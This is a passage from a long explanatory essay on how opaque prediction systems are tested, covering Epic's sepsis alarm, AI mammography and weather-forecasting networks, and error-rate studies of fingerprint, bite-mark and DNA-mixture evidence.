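The trial took place in one country, with one program, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Those details matter because accuracy varies between settings. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled studies of programs reading mammograms on their own, using the AUC, the probability that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to one without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program would score 1. The average was about 0.89, but the expected range in a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96.

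### A sepsis alarm that few had checked

Epic Systems sells the record-keeping software used by more than half of American hospitals and health systems. In 2018, it released an alarm for sepsis, which contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. The program uses a patient's records to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and alerts staff if the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had adequately tested it. The first version was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum, and an expert could have read it. It was opaque mainly because Epic kept it proprietary.

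Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, got 0.63 when they checked it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The counts behind that figure give a better idea of what it meant on the wards:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 |
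| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The alarm missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and produced about seven false alarms for each true one. Many of its correct alerts were also of little use, because doctors had already begun treatment. Wong and colleagues found that the alarm identified only 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients who triggered an alert.

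Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's figures differed from the study's because the two had defined sepsis differently. Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. A program trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and its test results don't show whether it catches the cases they miss.

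Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after doctors had first ordered a relevant test or treatment, it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss. A program with no predictive power at that point is of little help to a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis, though some decline is natural because there is less information about a patient early on.

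Reading the formula might have exposed the fault sooner. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor who saw that an order raised the score could have guessed that the alarm partly reflected what doctors already suspected. This supports Caruana's point about inspection, although it was the external test that showed how bad the problem was.

### The replacement

Epic began work on a second version of its sepsis algorithm in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the company as saying that it had also switched to Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. The new program, which adds together many small decision trees, is more accurate than the old one but harder to understand. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records.

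*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version did better in all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, or roughly three to seven false alarms per true case. That threshold was a score of 14 in one system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or give its staff too many alerts.

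Even the new figures depend on whether researchers count patients or predictions. A patient's score changes throughout the stay, and most studies keep only the highest value before sepsis begins, but a nurse has to respond to scores as they arrive. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods. When each prediction was judged separately, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means false alarms rose from about six per true alarm to 24.

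The definition of sepsis also changes the result. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts without showing its scores to staff, then compared the scores with three official definitions. Under one definition, there were 2,366 cases of sepsis among 198,494 visits, and the AUC was 0.94. Under the other two, there were 3,881 cases with an AUC of 0.85 and 5,832 cases with an AUC of 0.89. An error rate therefore means little without the definition used to judge the predictions.

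As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version of the sepsis software, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The important question for either version is whether patients benefit, which studies of sepsis software seldom measure. Of the 11 emergency-care studies in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three measured what happened to patients or their treatment after hospitals began using an alarm.

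*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which one group's records carried an automatic warning that also went to a pharmacist. The typical wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours in that group and 3.0 hours in the other. Patients in the warning group also spent more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5). The study can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the pharmacist. Perhaps hospitals should use the two together, since an alarm only helps if someone responds to it.

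### How test results go out of date

A test shows how a program performs in its surroundings at one time. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives several examples of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a program was built or tested on and those it is now used on. A hospital may replace its record software, so that the same facts arrive in a different format. Wealthier people with different illnesses may move into its neighbourhood. A celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, and many more people then come in to ask about the condition.

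Doctors also change their behaviour in response to the program. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics. If an alarm prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for a reason other than sepsis, the records may show a case of sepsis that the alarm correctly predicted. Wong, Currey and colleagues warn that this could have inflated their results. They found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. Conversely, an early alert will look false if it leads to treatment that prevents sepsis.

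The usual remedy for distribution shift is to retrain the program on recent data, but that produces a different program. Hatherley notes that new data sometimes makes a program less accurate, at least for some groups. If two hospitals retrain the same program separately, it may give different diagnoses for identical patients. Doctors learn from experience when to rely on a program, so even a real improvement can cause problems at first. Research has found that people working with a program can do markedly worse just after an update, until they adjust. The underlying problem, which Hatherley calls "update opacity", is that users can't tell how or why the program's behaviour has changed.

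The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. Researchers in Norway later compared that version with version 2.1 on old mammograms, in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure hardly changed (44.5% against 45.0%). This suggests that the update is safe and probably useful, but the evidence for it comes from old mammograms, whereas the earlier version had passed a randomised trial.

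The maker of the diabetic-eye system was more cautious when it adapted the software to a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye instead of two. The company paid for a new prospective study at eight primary care sites in 2023, described in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, and the researchers publicly registered their targets and methods. A new camera changes every image the software receives, so the old result would have been weak evidence of how well the software worked with the new one.

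### When a doctor disagrees with the program

Most medical programs advise a doctor, who may have reached a different conclusion. Two doctors who disagree can question each other, but an opaque program provides no explanation of what it detected that the doctor did not. Computational reliabilism suggests following the doctor or the program, whichever is more reliable.

Suppose a program and a doctor each judge whether a patient has a certain disease. The program is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and their errors are independent. The chance that the program is right and the doctor wrong is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. When they disagree, the program is right in 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69%, of cases. This is a reason to favour the program's answer, but a much weaker one than its 90% accuracy suggests.

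If the program is right only 75% of the time for patients like this one, perhaps because few of them were in its training data, the same calculation gives it a 43% chance of being right, and the doctor should keep to the original diagnosis. Hatherley objects to the reliabilist answer because reliability can differ between the whole population, the local community and people with a particular disease, and it is often unclear which of these groups the doctor should go by. The objection doesn't refute the principle, but it shows that testing must measure more than a single overall error rate.

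Doctors sometimes disagree with a program's warnings, so some argue that a less accurate program may lead to better care if doctors understand it. Suppose 100 patients have a disease. A black box flags 90 of them, but doctors distrust it and act on half its warnings, so 45 patients are treated. A program they understand flags only 80, but they act on three-quarters of its warnings and treat 60. Hatherley and colleagues add that explaining an output is different from justifying it. Software that highlights part of a scan shows the doctor where it found something, but gives little reason to agree that it is cancer.

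The cases here give mixed evidence on whether doctors respond so differently. Staff who receive seven false alarms for every true one have good reason to ignore an alarm, even one with a clear explanation, and Epic reduced that ratio with a less readable program. In MASAI, however, the program's marks gave radiologists something they could examine for themselves. A readable program may be better when doctors can use its reasons to dismiss false alarms quickly, and a trial could compare readable and less readable programs directly.

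The diabetic-eye system avoids the problem by leaving the doctor out of the decision, so it matters who is responsible for a mistake. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which is still unusual.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the evidence the FDA requires depends on the device's risk and novelty. Most AI devices reach the market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often takes no prospective study. A device with no such predecessor, like the eye system in 2018, needs a fuller review. A law passed in December 2022 lets makers submit a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the updates they intend to make and how they will test each one. If the FDA approves the plan, they can release those updates without a new application. Other significant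 changes need fresh review. Makers must report serious injuries and malfunctions, but no general rule requires them to keep measuring accuracy in every hospital that uses the device.

In 2016, Congress exempted some programs that advise doctors from these rules. One of the conditions is that the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice, so a program can be regulated because it is opaque. The FDA's 2022 guidance gave software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a regulated device. By then, the first version of Epic's sepsis alarm had spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation. The agency loosened parts of the guidance in January 2026, but the condition about independent review is in the statute.

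In the European Union, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs approval from an independent assessor called a notified body. The maker must supply a clinical evaluation, keep collecting evidence once the product is on sale, and seek approval for significant changes. The EU's AI Act adds requirements for training data, stated accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, and users must be able to interpret the output. These added requirements do not yet bind makers of medical devices. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028. Neither the EU nor the United States generally requires a randomised trial showing that patients benefit.

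Much of the checking therefore falls to hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise each hospital to validate the sepsis alarm on its own patients, and a silent run like the one in Massachusetts is a safe way to begin. Small hospitals will find this difficult. A hospital needs about 370 cases of sepsis to estimate the alarm's sensitivity to within five percentage points. The two smallest hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues together saw 102 in five and a half months. At their average rate, one hospital would need more than three years to see enough cases, and Epic might well update the program before the test was finished.

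## Weather forecasts made by neural networks

A weather service gets new cases to test its forecasts against every day, while a small hospital may wait years for enough cases to test a sepsis alarm. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies national weather services across Europe, starts a new global forecast every six hours. Within days, anyone with measurements of the actual weather can score it. The forecast also can't change the weather it predicts, whereas a sepsis alarm can change the patient's outcome.

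Meteorologists have therefore been able to adopt neural networks quickly, even though they can't follow how the networks work. "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," says Michael Lowry, a hurricane expert in Miami, in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), and he says the same of their mistakes. He also calls a Google DeepMind network the best-performing computer model forecasters have ever seen.

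### From past weather to a forecast

A conventional forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. A supercomputer then solves the equations for moving air, heat and moisture in small time steps. A neural network also predicts each state from the one before, but developers fit its calculation to past weather instead of deriving it from physics.

Neural networks that forecast the weather usually learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model that fills the gaps between them. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained GraphCast, a DeepMind network, on 39 years of this data. GraphCast takes in two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, each with 227 values at about a million points around the globe, and predicts the state six hours later. Training adjusted the network's 36.7 million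 internal numbers to make its predictions match ERA5 more closely. To make a ten-day forecast, the computer feeds each prediction back in to get the next one, completing 40 steps in under a minute.

Neural network forecasts still depend partly on physics-based models. Such a model helped to produce ERA5, and most networks start each forecast from an estimate of current conditions that was made with one.

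### Two ways to score a forecast

The usual score for single forecasts is the root mean square error (RMSE). If the errors in *n* forecasts are *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on, then

RMSE = √[(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *e*ₙ²) / *n*]

Suppose three temperature forecasts are wrong by 1, 1 and 5 degrees. The squared errors add up to 27, their mean is 9, and the RMSE is 3 degrees. This is higher than the average error of 2.3 degrees because squaring gives the large miss more weight.

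Forecasters also produce ensembles, sets of forecasts that differ slightly and together show how likely each outcome is. For these, the standard score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ [*F*(*z*) − *H*(*z*)]² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the share of the ensemble that forecasts a value of *z* or less, and *H*(*z*) is 0 when *z* is below the observed value and 1 otherwise. A lower score is better.

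Suppose one ensemble's three forecasts are 19, 21 and 23 degrees, another's are all 21, and the temperature turns out to be 23. For the first ensemble, *F* is 1/3 between 19 and 21 degrees and 2/3 between 21 and 23, so the score is 2 × (1/3)² + 2 × (2/3)² = 1.11. The second scores 2, although its average forecast is the same. If the temperature had been 21, the second would have scored a perfect 0 and the first 0.44. Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probabilities they believe.

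### GraphCast and GenCast

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physics-based forecast, on the weather of 2018, which was not in the training data. GraphCast had a lower root mean square error on 90.3% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, height and time ahead that they tested. Most of the combinations where it did worse were in the stratosphere, which the developers had given little weight in training.

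RMSE can favour a vague forecast. If a storm may pass either north or south of a town, a forecast that spreads it over both paths will often score better than one that picks a path and is wrong half the time. GraphCast's longer forecasts were blurry for this reason. Lam and colleagues therefore blurred each system's forecasts by the amount that most improved its score, and GraphCast still scored better on 88.0% of the combinations.

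Someone deciding whether to evacuate needs to see the separate paths a storm might take. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes a DeepMind network that starts each step from random noise and refines it into a plausible next state of the atmosphere. Different noise gives a different forecast, so the developers could produce an ensemble of 50. In tests on 2019 weather, GenCast had a significantly better CRPS (a measure of error in probabilistic forecasts) than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time.

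These percentages overstate the amount of evidence, because a system that predicts Tuesday's temperature well at one height will probably do so at the next height up. The developers also ran both tests themselves, on past years. Running such networks every day beside the physics-based systems was a stronger test.

### The record in daily use

ECMWF put a neural network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into operation in February 2025. On 1 July, ECMWF (2025) announced an ensemble version with 51 forecasts. ECMWF still runs its physics-based system alongside AIFS, so each day provides more forecasts to compare. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that AIFS's errors several days ahead were typically 5–15% smaller than the physics-based system's for most variables. AIFS also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but it made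 them too weak, so its errors in their strength were generally larger.

ECMWF (2026) released new versions of both systems on 12 May, so these figures describe their predecessors. The new AIFS also corrected a fault in its vertical air motion, which had been too strong near the top of the atmosphere. ECMWF noted that this correction did not directly improve the scores. A network can evidently forecast temperature and wind well while getting vertical motion wrong. This may not matter to someone who only wants tomorrow's temperature, but anyone who uses the vertical motion needs a separate test of it.

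A network that behaves more realistically can forecast worse. AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of very small disturbances in a real atmosphere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of one network, Pangu-Weather, that move forward by different amounts of time. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps behaved more like a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The paper suggests that networks forecast well partly because their training data leave out small, fast motions, whose errors would otherwise spread.

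Hurricanes are a harder test. The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in 2025, after testing with partners that one of its officials calls thorough in WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026). For *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), Alet, Andersson and colleagues settled the design of DeepMind's cyclone model before evaluating it, and trained it only on data from before each test year. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its average predicted position five days ahead was off by 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The model, which DeepMind also trained on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, forecast storm strength better than a specialised American hurricane model.

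Some of the paper's authors work at the hurricane centre, but outsiders could check the forecasts too, because DeepMind has published them live since June 2025. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reports a preliminary comparison across 13 storms by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami. DeepMind's average error at five days was 165 nautical miles (306 km), compared with 360 (667 km) for the main American physics-based model. McNoldy left out the European model, which is usually more accurate than the American one.

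The centre's staff do not rely on any single model. In 2026, they added DeepMind's model to some of the blends they use for guidance, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Dan Brown, who runs operations there, warns that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

A good record over several seasons does not show how well a network will forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They used FourCastNet, a network that needs little enough computing to be trained many times, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. From one copy of the training data, they removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988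 hectopascals (hPa). Stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres, so this removed roughly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest classes.

The cut removed a quarter of the data, and that loss alone might have harmed the network. As a control, Sun and colleagues randomly removed the same amount from another copy of the data but kept the strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each reduced copy and five more on the full data, then tested them all on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

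The networks trained on the full or control data forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated the storms' strength. The networks trained without strong cyclones followed a growing storm for about a day, then stalled at around 980 hPa, while Category 5 in this dataset means below 970 hPa. When these networks started from a storm that was already strong, they forecast that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, a forecaster using them would have expected a Category 3 storm and seen no sign of a problem in the output.

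These networks were about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strongest ones. An average can hide such a failure. Suppose a network's errors are normally 1 unit, but 10 units in one value out of 10,000. The mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 100, or about 1.01, and the RMSE rises by only 0.5%. Forecasters can avoid this by scoring cyclone forecasts separately, but they cannot do so for a kind of storm that has never occurred.

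Sun and colleagues also trained networks on data that lacked strong cyclones in only one ocean. These networks did forecast Category 5 storms there with some skill, apparently because they had learned from similar storms in other oceans. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be a real example. In April 2024, the area around Dubai had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, almost twice the local maximum in the training data. GraphCast and AIFS each predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The training data contained similar storms elsewhere with at least as much rain, and the researchers found no evidence that the networks had extrapolated from weaker ones.

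The removal experiment tested one fairly old network and one kind of weather. The researchers expect other networks to fail in the same way because those networks learn in much the same way, but this is still a prediction.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for the same weakness in ordinary data. They collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record for the month, including more than 160,000 heat records in 2020. The AI models mostly beat HRES on average weather, but HRES had smaller errors on the records at almost every lead time. The AI models fell further short the more a record was exceeded. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks had a structural problem with extrapolation.

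Several replies followed in October 2026. In one, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) objected that the networks in that study aim at the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES gives one possible outcome. If there is a 20% chance of 42 degrees and an 80% chance of 37, the average is 38. A network that forecasts 38 will look badly wrong if the temperature reaches 42, even though it estimated the average correctly.

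Scoring only the days on which a record was broken creates another difficulty. Someone who forecast a record every day would do well, because the false alarms would never count. Zhang and colleagues knew this and also tested cases where the forecast itself broke the record, and HRES won that test too. However, Zhang later co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that the winner depends on the score. HRES tended to come first when only observed extremes counted, while AI models generally did better on weighted scores that also included false alarms.

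Ensembles allow a fairer comparison, because both kinds of model then forecast probabilities. Wessel and colleagues found that 39–45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9–17%. WeatherNext 2 also did better on scores that count false alarms, which matters because an ensemble could miss fewer records just by spreading its forecasts widely. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four AI ensembles and found a similar advantage for heat and cold. For wind, the advantage shrank with more extreme records and longer forecasts.

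The known outcomes are partly estimates. When Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined single forecasts for 2020, they found that changing the dataset used as the truth could reverse the ranking. Wessel and colleagues also checked their results against weather stations, which makes their finding on heat more convincing.

Some of the newer systems are still weak at forecasting cyclone winds. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that a DeepMind ensemble predicted storm positions better than the physics-based one for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but underestimated the peak winds.

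The replies answer Zhang and colleagues well, but the removal experiment less well. A local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data, as in Dubai, whereas Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for the whole world. The point about averages cannot explain their result either, because the control networks were trained the same way and did forecast the storms. Repeating the experiment with one of the newer ensembles would most directly show whether they have the same fault.

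### Why a climate projection is harder to test

Researchers also build networks that simulate the atmosphere for decades or longer, hoping to estimate how the climate will change. A service that makes one five-day forecast a day can check 365 forecasts against the weather in little more than a year. A projection for the year 2100, like the model of buried nuclear waste, has only one outcome, which will come too late to help anyone decide whether to trust it.

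Projections of rare events are especially hard to check. Sun and colleagues estimate that rain as heavy as Dubai's falls there about once in 150 years. Such an event has a 23% chance of occurring in a 40-year record. If none occurred, the record would fit a projection of once in 300 years about equally well. The climate is also changing, so even a longer record would describe conditions that may no longer apply.

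Sun and colleagues, in their work on cyclones, suggest checking a network against hundreds of years of weather simulated by a physics-based climate model. This would supply many test cases and could expose a network that gets rare storms wrong. But the simulated weather would come from another model, so a good score would show only that the network reproduces that model. Scientists can't check physics-based climate models against the future either, but they have independent reasons to expect the laws of motion and heat to hold in a warmer world. They have no such assurance about patterns that a network has fitted to past weather.

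## Fingerprint examiners and DNA software in court

A fingerprint examiner may never find out whether an identification was right, whereas a weather forecaster can check a forecast within days. Nobody saw who left the print at the crime scene, and a conviction doesn't prove the examiner right, because the jury may have relied on the examiner's own testimony. Examiners worked for about a century without a large test of their accuracy, yet the US Department of Justice called fingerprinting infallible in a 1984 handbook.

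In 2004, after terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the investigation belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American living in Oregon. Spanish authorities could not confirm the match, which was wrong. The examiner had marked seven features in the print and then reinterpreted five of them to fit Mayfield's.

### Judging examiners by their answers

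The US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed this kind of evidence in 2016. It separated objective methods from subjective ones. In an objective method, such as the analysis of DNA from a single person, written procedures leave little to judgement, and scientists can test each step separately. In a subjective method, the examiner decides which features to compare and how much similarity is enough. Nobody has specified those decisions precisely enough to test them one by one, so PCAST concluded that scientists must treat the method as a "black box" in the examiner's head. In a black-box study, many examiners judge many pairs of samples, and researchers who know the true sources count the mistakes.

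PCAST held that a subjective method is valid only if several black-box studies, done by different groups under suitable conditions, have measured its accuracy. It did not accept certificates, codes of ethics or years of experience as substitutes. Without a measured error rate, it argued, an examiner's statement that two samples are similar is "scientifically meaningless". This standard is stricter than computational reliabilism, which counts expert judgement as one sign that a process is reliable.

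The FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had invented its criteria without showing that other scientists accepted them, and had not made clear how many studies were needed. PCAST asked for more than one, but any particular number is partly arbitrary. The FBI's complaint is weaker against the basic requirement to test how often examiners get the right answer. PCAST repeated in an addendum that this is the only way to learn how reliable such a method is.

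### The fingerprint studies

The FBI and Noblis, a scientific nonprofit, had already run the first large study of this kind, *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). The study used 356 prints like those found at crime scenes. The researchers collected them from 21 people, so they knew which finger had made each one. They combined these with reference prints to make 744 pairs, 520 from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, they searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for prints that looked alike.

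Each of 169 practising examiners judged about 100 pairs of prints. They could dismiss a print as too poor to use, match it to the reference print, exclude the reference print as the source, or call the comparison inconclusive. Examiners made six false matches in the 4,083 comparisons of different fingers where they considered the print usable, a rate of about 0.1%. Wrong exclusions were much more common, at 7.5% of same-finger pairs. About 85% of the examiners made at least one wrong exclusion, although 65% of participants said they were unaware of having made one since their training.

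No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would probably have caught all six errors. Many laboratories have a second examiner check each match, but PCAST pointed out that this examiner often knows the first one's conclusion.

The participants knew they were taking a test, and most had volunteered. The researchers thought it impractical to test a representative sample of American examiners, so the true rate in casework could be higher or lower. PCAST calculated that the false-match rate could be as high as 1 in 306 on the FBI's data. A second study, by another crime laboratory, gave a much higher estimate, 1 in 24, though PCAST thought problems with the studies might explain part of the difference.

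People easily misread these rates. The 0.1% is the share of different-finger pairs that examiners wrongly matched, but the National Institute of Justice, a research agency in the Department of Justice, took it to mean that 1 in 1,000 declared matches was wrong. The share of declared matches that are wrong also depends on how many of the pairs examiners see come from the same finger.

Suppose examiners match 60% of same-finger pairs and 0.1% of different-finger pairs. If they judge 100,000 pairs and half come from the same finger, they will make 30,000 correct matches and 50 false ones, so about one match in 600 is wrong. If only 1,000 of the pairs come from the same finger, as might happen when a computer search supplies long lists of candidates, they will make 600 correct matches and 99 false ones, so about one match in seven is wrong.

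The newest large study concerns exactly such searches. The FBI's current database is bigger than the one used in 2011, so it can return closer lookalikes. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested 156 examiners on pairs drawn from it. Each examiner received 20 same-finger and 80 different-finger pairs. The researchers did not tell them the proportion, as To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, explain. The 14,224 responses divided as follows:

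| Response | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---|---|
| **Match** | 62.6% | 0.2% (false matches) |
| **Exclusion** | 4.2% (misses) | 69.8% |
| **Inconclusive** | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| **Print unusable** | 15.8% | 17.2% |

Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database had led to more false matches. The 2011 miss rate of 7.5% left out unusable prints, which the new rate includes. Without them, the new rate is about 5%.

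One participant made most of the false matches. A juror therefore can't assume that the average applies to the examiner in the witness box, whose error rate may be much higher or lower. By the 3/*n* rule, even an examiner who made no false matches in all 80 different-finger pairs could have an error rate of nearly 4%. For this reason, PCAST wanted laboratories to keep testing their examiners, preferably by slipping test cases into their ordinary work.

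### Bite marks

Forensic dentists who compare bite marks also rely on trained judgement, but they did badly in the few tests conducted. In a 2001 study described by PCAST, ten certified specialists examined marks that researchers had made by clamping dental models onto freshly slaughtered pigs. Their average false-positive rate was 15.9%.

In most of those tests, the correct set of teeth was among the choices, so a specialist could do well by picking the closest one. That habit would be dangerous in a real case if the police had arrested the wrong person. In a 2010 study, researchers made some of the bites with teeth that were not among the choices. The certified specialists still attributed 17% of those bites to one of the other people.

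PCAST found that bite-mark examiners could not even agree consistently on whether an injury was a human bite. It judged bite-mark analysis far from valid and advised against spending much money trying to improve it. Fingerprint examiners and forensic dentists had both testified with great confidence, and before these tests a juror had no good way to tell whose confidence was justified.

### How to count an inconclusive answer

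An examiner who answers "inconclusive" has declined to decide whether two samples have the same source. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that this can be a legitimate answer but that courts have struggled to interpret it. Inconclusive answers also make error rates hard to calculate.

Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs of cartridge cases fired by different guns. They correctly exclude 650 pairs, wrongly match 10 and call 340 inconclusive.

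| Treatment of the 340 | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 10 / 1,000 | 1.0% |
| **Neither, so left out** | 10 / 660 | 1.5% |
| **Wrong** | 350 / 1,000 | 35% |

Leaving out inconclusive answers makes little difference to the false match rate for fingerprints. The six false matches in the FBI and Noblis study give a rate of 1 in 680 with those answers included and about 1 in 604 without them, as PCAST calculated it. The dispute matters more for firearms. CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, reports that examiners were far more likely to answer "inconclusive" when the samples came from different sources, although they should have excluded nearly all such pairs.

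*A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) lists Dror, Scurich, Dorfman and Valliant among those who regard inconclusive answers as potential errors. If the marks on two cartridge cases are clear enough to show that different guns fired them, an examiner who answers "inconclusive" has failed at the task. Examiners taking a test may also choose "inconclusive" on hard pairs to avoid mistakes. If they would have declared a match in a real case, the test will make them look more accurate than they are.

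Arkes and Koehler argue that researchers can leave out "inconclusive" answers. Other critics of Dror and Scurich add that an error is a false assertion, and an examiner who answers "inconclusive" asserts nothing about the source. A smudged print may not contain enough detail for anyone to identify its source. The researchers know whose finger made the print, but they have no independent way of knowing whether it contains enough detail, so they can't mark "inconclusive" right or wrong.

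Both sides have a point, because they measure different things. In its summary, CSAFE favours counting inconclusive answers as correct when rating individual examiners and as wrong when rating the whole process. *Inconclusive Decisions and Error Rates in Forensic Science* (Swofford, Lund and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between whether an analyst followed the method and how well the method tells same-source pairs from different-source ones.

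A juror who hears that an examiner declared a match can avoid part of the problem by asking how much more often examiners declare a match when the prints come from the same finger than when they don't. In the study by Hicklin and colleagues, examiners declared a match for 62.6% of same-finger pairs and 0.2% of different-finger pairs, so a match was about 300 times as common when the finger was the same. They answered "inconclusive" for 17.5% of same-finger pairs and 12.9% of different-finger pairs, a ratio of about 1.4, which makes that answer very weak evidence either way. Neither ratio depends on whether inconclusive answers are counted as errors.

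The calculation does not rule out the possibility that examiners behave differently when they know they are being tested. The FBI and Noblis researchers agreed that hidden tests would be ideal but thought them hard to arrange, because most laboratories handle physical evidence that must have a documented history. The argument about firearms has continued, and Undark (2026) reported new criticism of an analysis Scurich published in 2025.

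### Software that interprets mixed DNA

Programs that interpret DNA also report a ratio. A swab from a gun may contain DNA from several people who handled it, in unknown proportions. Laboratory instruments record peaks that each correspond to a genetic variant. The peaks from different people overlap, and those from someone who left very little DNA may not appear at all. Examiners used to interpret such mixtures largely by judgement, and PCAST found this method unreliable.

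TrueAllele, sold by the American company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, developed in New Zealand and Australia, do the job by calculation. Each program tries out a very large number of possible combinations of genetic profiles and gives more weight to those that would produce peaks like the ones observed. It then calculates a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(peaks | the suspect contributed) / P(peaks | an unknown person contributed instead)

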